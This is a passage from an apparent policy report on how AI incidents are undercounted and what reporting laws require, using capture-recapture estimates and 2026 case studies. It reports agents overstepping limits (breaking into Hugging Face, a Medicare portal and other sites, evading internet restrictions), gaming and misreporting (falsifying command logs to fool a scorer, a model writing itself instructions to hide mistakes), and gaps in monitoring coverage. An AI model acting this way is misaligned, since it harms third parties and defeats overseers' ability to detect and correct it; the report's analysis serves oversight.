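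Insurance Business argues that insurers should pay more attention to the timeline of OpenAI's disclosures than to any safety paper. That is sensible as long as insurers distinguish slow detection from slow reporting. Penalising a company for disclosing a June incident in October would strengthen its incentive not to search old logs.

Outsiders found many of the most serious incidents first, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. An incident is usually serious because it hurts people outside the company, and they are likely to notice. Outsiders would therefore reveal some of the worst incidents first even if every developer published everything the day it found out.

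The favourable reading has a similar weakness. If nobody outside a company has noticed an incident, the public can learn of it only from the company or its staff. Nearly every known incident of this kind is therefore one that the company chose to disclose, however many others it did not, so the 2026 cases can't show what fraction of such incidents the companies reported.

The events in the table are also a poor basis for comparing developers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for eight of the nine, but they are also the two companies known to have searched millions of their own records. An assurer who ranked developers by their known incidents would place these two last, partly because they had searched.

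## Estimating the incidents a record leaves out

The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 can't show how many others the companies left out. Criminologists have the same problem with crimes that never reach the police, and they call the unknown number the dark figure. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies the term to AI incidents and argues that the gap is built into the record, because the company that runs the agents also controls what outsiders learn about them. To estimate the gap, an assurer needs a second source, such as a list of incidents that someone else compiled or a count of how often nothing went wrong.

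### How an event gets into a public database

Three public databases collect incidents from many companies. In the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, people submit reports, mostly press articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and group news articles. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is an independent collection that also includes disputes that may not have harmed anyone.

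Before an event appears in one of these databases, somebody has to notice it, realise that an AI system was involved and tell an outsider. A journalist usually has to think it worth a story. Then a volunteer or the OECD's software has to find the article. Suppose people notice 500 of 1,000 incidents and talk publicly about 100 of them, and the press covers 20. If a database picks up 15 of those, it holds 1.5% of all incidents, and finding all 20 would raise that to only 2%.

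News coverage also affects which incidents are recorded. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) note in *Scheming in the wild* that technical failures that kill nobody are also unlikely to make the news.

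McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own lists, but writes eight years on that they have not. Companies fear lawsuits. Governments have long collected reports of security flaws, but collecting data that could make powerful companies liable is politically much harder.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Mengesha and colleagues list three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use a system, how often it does harm when they use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Two imaginary companies show what can go wrong:

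| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out by its agents | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 50 |
| Incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 4% |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 2 |

Company D's agents are five times as dangerous per task, but it has only a fifth as many entries.

A company can also look worse because it publishes more. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 came from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR could include only cases that a company had described in enough detail, so the difference is not evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

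Entries also vary widely in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But three of the 2025 entries each summarised many cases, so the 12 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold.

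Self-driving cars offer a rare way to check how much an incident record leaves out, because companies that test them in California must report their collisions to the state. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for delays in news coverage did not raise it much.

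Some of this mismatch is unsurprising, because the database also covers other places and many collisions are too minor to interest a journalist. But anyone using the database to judge whether California's collisions were rising or falling would have done little better than chance. The individual entries were more useful than the count. From them, Abraham and colleagues could identify when Cruise started and stopped operating in California, which greatly changed the number of driverless cars on the road.

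### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then taking another. If 40% of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with lists of incidents.

Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 16 appear on both. The first list contains 16 of the 40 incidents on the second, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, then

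total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 60 × 40 ÷ 16 = 150

The two lists hold 60 + 40 − 16 = 84 distinct incidents, so about 66 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 200.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Databases that draw on the same news break this assumption. If the press covered 150 incidents and each database picked some of them at random, the estimate of 150 would be right for incidents in the news. But it would still be 150 if another 1,000 incidents had never reached the press. Adding a third database built on news would not reveal them either.

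Severity causes a similar problem, because serious incidents are easier to notice and so more likely to be on both lists. Here are the same two lists divided by severity:

| | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 20 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Minor incidents | 40 | 22 | 4 | 220 |
| All incidents together | 60 | 40 | 16 | 150 |

The separate estimates add up to 250, so the estimate that lumped all the incidents together was 100 too low. An assurer should estimate each severity level separately if the lists are long enough.

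Other mistakes make the estimate too high. An analyst may fail to match two databases' entries for the same event because they describe it differently. If that happened to four of the 16 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 150 to 200. The estimate would also be too high if the second list's compilers had deliberately looked for incidents missing from the first, because the lists would then hardly overlap.

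### Missing injuries in Michigan

In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed...* (2006), Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues applied capture–recapture to workplace injuries and illnesses. The official US figures come from a survey of employers. The researchers matched the people and companies in Michigan's part of the survey for 1999 to 2001 with four other sources, including workers' compensation claims.

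The official system missed 61% of the cases that appeared in at least one source. When the researchers added an estimate of the cases missing from every source, the figure rose to as much as 68%. At that upper estimate, out of every 1,000 injuries and illnesses, about 320 were in the official system, 500 were only in other sources and 180 were in none. Checking the other sources therefore found most of the cases the official system missed, and the count of those cases does not depend on the sources being independent.

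The estimate of 180 is less certain. An employer who gets a worker to accept first aid for a bad cut may keep the injury out of both the log and the compensation system. Injuries missing from both sources for the same reason would make the estimate too low, while failing to match one person's records across the two sources would make it too high. The study also can't show how many of the missing injuries employers hid, since workers may not have reported some of them and clerks may have misfiled others.

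Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for AI incidents. The available evidence is a few counts that include cases where nothing happened, and several outside lists of what agents did.

### Counts that include the uneventful cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful count. Its agents' attempts to trick real people in July 2026 came to light during a test in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the total number of attempts, or runs, as well as the number that went wrong:

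| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

A reader who knows the number of runs can calculate that something went wrong in about 8% of them, and in 21% of those with Mythos 5. No incident database allows this calculation. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI therefore reported them as a single incident, though another organisation could have counted 10 or 19 incidents.

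The rates also apply only to this test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond the task.

Even AISI found the problem partly by luck. The activity began on July 25, but nobody noticed until July 28, when an agent used the anonymity network Tor and set off a general security alert. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

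Monitoring coverage limits what a company can know. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples (individual pieces of the model's work) in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. In one of these cases, a model wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes, and the monitor took six weeks to catch it.

A monitor that reads a random 20% of samples is much more likely to find repeated behaviour than a single disastrous act. It has at most a one in five chance of catching something that happens only once, but its chance of seeing at least one case rises to 67% if the behaviour occurs in five samples and to 99% if it occurs in 20.

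An organisation can estimate the total number of incidents if it knows what share of the samples its monitor read. Ten cases in a random fifth of the samples suggest about 50 overall, or about 100 if the monitor recognises only half of the cases it reads. This method gives no estimate when the monitor read none of the samples, as happened with OpenAI's reasoning monitors in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

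### Traces that agents left on other people's websites

The best outside lists come from websites that OpenAI does not control. One such site is urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address for a user and can make the result public. Researchers led by the AI research organisation Transluce found that agents had used it to get around limits on their internet access. Their published dataset contains about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

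*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scans moved the earliest known activity back by about two months, to March 6, 2026. That day, an agent was looking for Thai drug enforcement statistics. When a direct request failed, it tried a tool that extracts text from web pages, and when that failed too, it wrote a program and put it inside a web address. Similar but simpler requests date from November 2025, though Cable and colleagues are less sure that the same agents made them.

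The scans also revealed three attempts in May and June to hack public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents' tasks had nothing to do with hacking. None of the three attempts seems to have succeeded, but users can keep their scans private, so the researchers could not rule out other attempts that did succeed. They linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents behind the German wiki posts, and OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own.

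A week later the researchers added a second web archive, Portugal's Arquivo.pt. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes further failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. Each new web archive has turned up new incidents, which suggests that the list is still incomplete.

Other investigators counted websites. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found 12 more sites after the German wiki. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that by the next day a group of volunteers had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security later put the number of targeted sites at 55.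 These figures should not be added together, because the lists probably overlap and a site where agents left messages is different from one where they looked for data.

These lists are also poorly suited to capture–recapture. One of the volunteers, the AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the wiki report's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He was looking for sites the report had not mentioned, so the small overlap between his list and the report's can't be used to estimate how many sites both missed. His method also finds only agents with similar habits. According to Fortune, roughly half of the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI. An agent with a less obvious name, or one that never posted anything in public, could be missing from every list.

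### What users posted on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compiled a different kind of list, using screenshots and chat links that people had shared on the social network X. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They identified 698 distinct incidents among more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026.

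The total number of conversations is unknown, so the share in which AI systems scheme can't be calculated from these two numbers. Dividing one by the other gives 0.4%, but the researchers collected posts by searching for words connected with AI and scheming, and people rarely post a conversation in which nothing strange happened.

The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. If growing interest in the topic had caused the whole rise in incidents, the two should have grown at about the same rate. Adjusting for the growth in posts leaves an almost threefold rise in incidents, but people may also have been using more agents or giving them longer tasks, and the study can't separate these effects from a change in the models' behaviour.

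This list is valuable mainly because it does not depend on companies or journalists. But users can fake screenshots, and they see only what a model does for them. No user could have posted about the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because it happened in an internal test.

### Concealed or never noticed

An outside list of incidents can help an assurer tell whether a company hid the incidents missing from its public record or never noticed them, but only if the assurer also has the company's internal logs. Suppose outsiders find 40 incidents, the logs show that staff had already noticed 24 of them, and the public record includes 16 of those 24. For these incidents, the detection share is 60% (24 ÷ 40) and the reporting share is 67% (16 ÷ 24). Without the logs, the assurer would know only that the public record contained 16 of the 40, which would also be true if staff had noticed just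 16 and reported them all.

Nobody has published such a comparison for an AI company. Transluce's data, for example, show when agents were active but not when anyone at OpenAI found out.

There is good evidence that organisations miss incidents even when they have no reason to hide them. AISI, whose job is to find dangerous behaviour, took three days to notice it in its own agents. Anthropic missed one of its four break-ins when it first searched its records. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that the first automated scan by Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, found only a quarter of the stolen or exposed secrets that a later analysis recovered.

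The evidence of concealment is thinner and mostly concerns the German wiki. The Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman wrote that OpenAI did not explain why it had kept its agents' activity quiet for months. The company said that a wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. Four people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen an investigation. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes both accounts, calls the denial quite narrow, but he finds it hard to see why OpenAI would attempt a cover-up when the evidence was on dozens of public websites.

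The anonymous sources describe something closer to choosing not to look for incidents than to hiding known ones. If they are right, this would lower the detection share rather than the reporting share.

However, some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not determined to hide its failures. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR also took these incidents as a reassuring sign that OpenAI's monitoring would catch more dangerous tendencies. That inference looks weaker now. Catching small incidents in monitored activity is little evidence of what happens elsewhere, and about two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that the reasoning monitors did not cover.

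On present evidence, more of the known gaps come from failure to notice incidents than from concealment. But this comparison is biased, because a company will admit that it missed something much more readily than that it hid it. OpenAI has said that reviewing its logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties about what it finds. If it also published the date on which its staff first noticed each incident, outsiders could compare those dates with their own lists and begin to estimate what share of the gaps comes from each cause.

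## What the law requires frontier developers to report

A law can remove a company's choice about what to report, but only for the incidents it covers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents. Few, if any, of the incidents that became public in 2026 are clearly covered by these laws.

### The rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027. All three cover frontier developers, meaning companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

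The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most powerful ones. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which adds specific deadlines. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

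| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
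| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
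| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, or 2 to 10 for the gravest | National market surveillance authorities | Nothing routinely | Set by each member state |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the state laws require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer that is still debating whether an event qualifies can argue that the 15 days have not started. That argument would be harder to make under the New York Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), because its 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. Illinois has the same rule.

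OpenAI had documented the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by August 12. If these deadlines had applied, the company would have had to report it by August 15 under the New York and Illinois rule and by August 27 under California's. It told the Australian agency on September 10. But the deadlines start only when a developer knows about an incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in. The report would also have gone to an American state office, not to Australia. None of the three state laws requires a developer to warn the owner of a system its model has broken into.

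The state penalties are small compared with what a serious incident can cost. In the earlier example, disclosing a serious incident cost the firm $100 million, and outsiders had a 20% chance of discovering it if the firm hid it. A $1 million penalty raises the average cost of hiding it from $20 million to only $20.2 million. The California and New York penalties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

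Confidentiality may encourage reporting more than the fines do. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. If a confidential report would cost the firm only $15 million, because customers and journalists never see it, the firm would do better to report the incident than to hide it, even without a fine.

The EU can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of revenue, which is $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue. If the company expected to pay the maximum fine on discovery, hiding the incident would cost it an average of 0.2 × ($100 million + $900 million) = $200 million, so it would disclose even in public. It would have less reason to disclose if it expected a much smaller fine from the AI Office.

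### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

1. **Stolen or altered weights:** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
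2. **Catastrophe:** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control:** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

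A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

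These thresholds leave large gaps. If a thief copied a model's weights and sold them to a criminal gang, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody got hurt. If an agent destroyed $900 million worth of a customer's data, the developer would not have to report that either, unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

The part of the same California law that protects employees uses a slightly wider definition, under which stolen weights count if the theft damages property, even if nobody is hurt. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what the company must report.

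New York originally planned a broader reporting duty. In the bill described by eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, reportable incidents could include break-ins by outsiders and alarming behaviour by the models. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Lawmakers later adopted California's definition of a reportable incident and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

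### Whether the Hugging Face breach met California's threshold

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the definition on the break-in by OpenAI's models in July. They ruled out the three categories that require actual harm, because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. That left deception, which has three elements:

| What the law requires | Why the breach might qualify | Why it might not |
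|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may have used every means available without trying to hide it |
| It happened outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan an attack on a real company | The agents were taking a hacking test at the time |
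| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack on their own | The financial damage was limited, and most improvements in AI capabilities also add to the risk |

All three elements must be present. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach.

Evidence published after their article makes it easier to argue that deception occurred. METR's investigators found that some agents had falsified the record of the commands they ran. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so OpenAI's lawyers could still say that the agents had not deceived the company. The evidence also does little to show that catastrophic risk had increased.

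California officials have since said that the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that threshold.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that nobody may know whether an incident involved deception or raised catastrophic risk until someone investigates it. Governments collect incident reports partly to find this out, but these laws require developers to report only if the answer is already yes.

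The exemption for tests also gives developers a reason to describe their tests broadly. If staff write in a test plan that they want to see whether a model will deceive its monitors, the developer can argue that any deception during the test is exempt, even if the model goes much further than anyone expected. That argument would be harder to make if staff wrote a narrow plan and instructed the model to stay within its limits.

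### Whether EU law covered the breach

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious under the AI Act if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is lower than the American one, because a single death can be enough whatever the model did. But it does not clearly cover a model that breaks into a company and does little damage, so Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

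Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One possible difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models that companies offer on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the breach. If a future breach involved only unreleased models, the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply to them.

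The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they learn that their model may be involved. They have two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on July 20, so if the breach counted as a serious one, its first report would have been due by July 25.

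OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that since August has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the Office had requested information about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Its request to Anthropic concerned the break-ins at three outside organisations.

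Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, as does Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. A request for information is not a finding that either company broke the law. But it shows one strength of the EU system, that the regulator can ask for more when a report lacks detail. SB 53 tells California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but gives it no power to demand more.

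OpenAI did not treat every incident the same way. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, the name of a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke the rule or correctly decided that this incident fell below the threshold.

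Incidents could be just as hard to count under Article 73, which uses the same definition. The Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that the draft assumes a single agent fails once. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If high-risk systems failed together like that, a provider might conclude that no single failure had caused serious harm and report nothing.

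### How the rules shape the record

Because the reporting threshold is high, companies can choose whether to report near misses and most real incidents. A developer can publish small incidents that make it look careful and keep quiet about an escape that hurt nobody, without breaching its duty to report under the state laws. The official record may therefore contain very little. California's first yearly summary, due from January 1, 2027, could be almost empty after a year in which agents broke into Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and several other systems.

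Members of the public can also submit reports through the state's reporting portal, according to its page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This could help when an incident harms someone outside the company. But the state is only required to review developers' reports, and people outside a company usually can't report an incident that never leaves its network.

The computing threshold creates another gap. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that trains a capable model with less computing power may have no duty to report what the model does. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that computing power is a poor guide to the risk from agents. They would also consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools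 it can control. They add that when anyone can download a model, its developer may never see the incidents, so other companies in the supply chain should report them too.

All three states also require large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their own models internally. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, because a developer that assesses less has less to report. The same incentive kept firms from checking for pollution.

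The state laws limit this problem but don't remove it. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses the risks of internal use. It can be fined for breaking that framework, so it probably can't skip assessments altogether. But it writes the framework itself, so it can lower its risk of a fine by promising yearly checks instead of weekly ones.

Even when a developer must report, it can choose what to include. The states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, OpenAI could have truthfully written that models under test had reached the internet and broken into another company's systems, without mentioning the alarm in June that staff decided to ignore or the monitors that were not running.

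Arnold and Llerena list questions that would make such omissions harder: how difficult the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long the developer took to detect and stop the incident, whether it had seen similar events before, and how quickly it warned those affected. A developer could still lie in its answers, but it could no longer leave out an earlier warning just because nobody had asked about it.

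The state laws also don't clearly require a developer to update its first report. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", so if it discovers a month later that an agent took ten times as much data as it first thought, it can probably leave the report as it is. The laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. But they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which might easily include a first report written in a hurry.

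### What the Illinois audits will cover

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

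The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, which the auditor does not have to check. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor would look at that process. But the auditor could find the process sound without searching the logs for incidents the developer should have reported.

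Another part of the law suggests that lawmakers may have intended a broader audit. Illinois will let developers follow a federal reporting regime instead of its own, but only if that regime requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessments. Requiring the same of the state's own audits would be a simple improvement. Even then, the auditor would be checking for incidents that meet the legal definition, and almost no incidents meet it.

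### Proposals for broader reporting

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Developers could no longer choose which close calls to mention |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Escapes from tests would count even if the developer never released the model |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The developer's account would no longer be the main evidence |
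| Make it easier to trace agents to their developers | Victims could find out whose agent attacked them |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could check what happened and when staff noticed |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Coming forward would cost less |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Reports would be more likely to prevent a repeat |

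Existing state laws already cover some incidents in internal use, since the deception category is not limited to released models. Extending the laws to training and evaluation would therefore make little difference unless lawmakers also lowered the threshold for reporting.

Better tracing and record-keeping would help outsiders tell whether a developer hid an incident or failed to notice it. When Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, it did not know whose agent had broken in. If Hugging Face could have traced the agent to OpenAI on its own, OpenAI would have had less control over when the public found out. Logs with reliable dates would show how long a developer had known about an incident before reporting it.

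Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an incident could teach the government or the public. Surprising events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety controls would be candidates. They would also require reports of stolen models and loss of control even if nobody was harmed. Because the kinds of incidents that are most informative will change over time, they want regulators to have the power to update the list of reportable incidents and to investigate when they need more detail.

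They also recommend periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response. A developer might list a quarter's incidents in one document, which would take less time than filing a separate report for each. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reporting also avoids the temptation to rush assessments just before a model's release.

Periodic reports could also make the absence of a reported incident more informative. At present, a developer with no reportable incidents and one that is hiding an incident both send the state nothing. If both had to sign a quarterly list of incidents, the second would have to make a false statement to keep its incident hidden. Prosecutors could charge Cruise because it had filed a false crash report, and a false report is usually easier to prove than a failure to report. A quarterly list would not help with incidents the developer had never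 noticed, and urgent cases would still need a much shorter deadline.

California and Illinois expressly allow officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but not summaries of internal risk assessments. New York allows its office to share both. Arnold and Llerena think national security agencies may need the internal assessments most, because these could reveal dangerous behaviour before it produces a reportable incident.

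### The federal process

Congress has not passed a law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. But in October 2026, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force later put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of working out how they should do this.

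The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents and near misses. They ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and investigate the root cause. They also provide channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the government. Following the guidance would produce a much fuller record than a short and plain statement, but it is voluntary. It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the task force's demand.

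State law could give federal guidance more force. California and New York can let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would be breaking state law. The October guidance might qualify one day, but it covers many events that the state laws leave out, so a developer that wanted to report as little as possible would have no reason to choose it.

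### Burden, lawsuits and floods of reports

According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, business groups and OpenAI opposed SB 53 and argued for a single national policy. Anthropic also said it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. A patchwork of state laws is less of a concern now that all three states use the same definition. Developers still deal with different deadlines and offices, but these differences are fairly small.

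Writing a short report takes little work, but finding out what happened takes much more, and a 72-hour deadline may arrive while engineers are still trying to stop an agent. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a full report later. This would work only if the full report were compulsory, since a developer could otherwise stop at the notice.

Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies and people a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. They also point out that there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so even honest reports may be hard to compare.

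The risk of lawsuits is a stronger objection. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The exemptions from public records laws stop a journalist from obtaining the report under those laws, but SB 53 does not expressly bar a court from seeing it. In Illinois, the developer must send its report to the attorney general, who can sue the developer for breaking the law that requires the report.

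The European Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the facts in the report could still help somebody prove it.

Voluntary reporting has its own legal risks. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that say nothing. A reporting duty that applied to every company would reduce this disadvantage, because filing a report would no longer make a company stand out. It would not protect a company that reported something much worse than its competitors.

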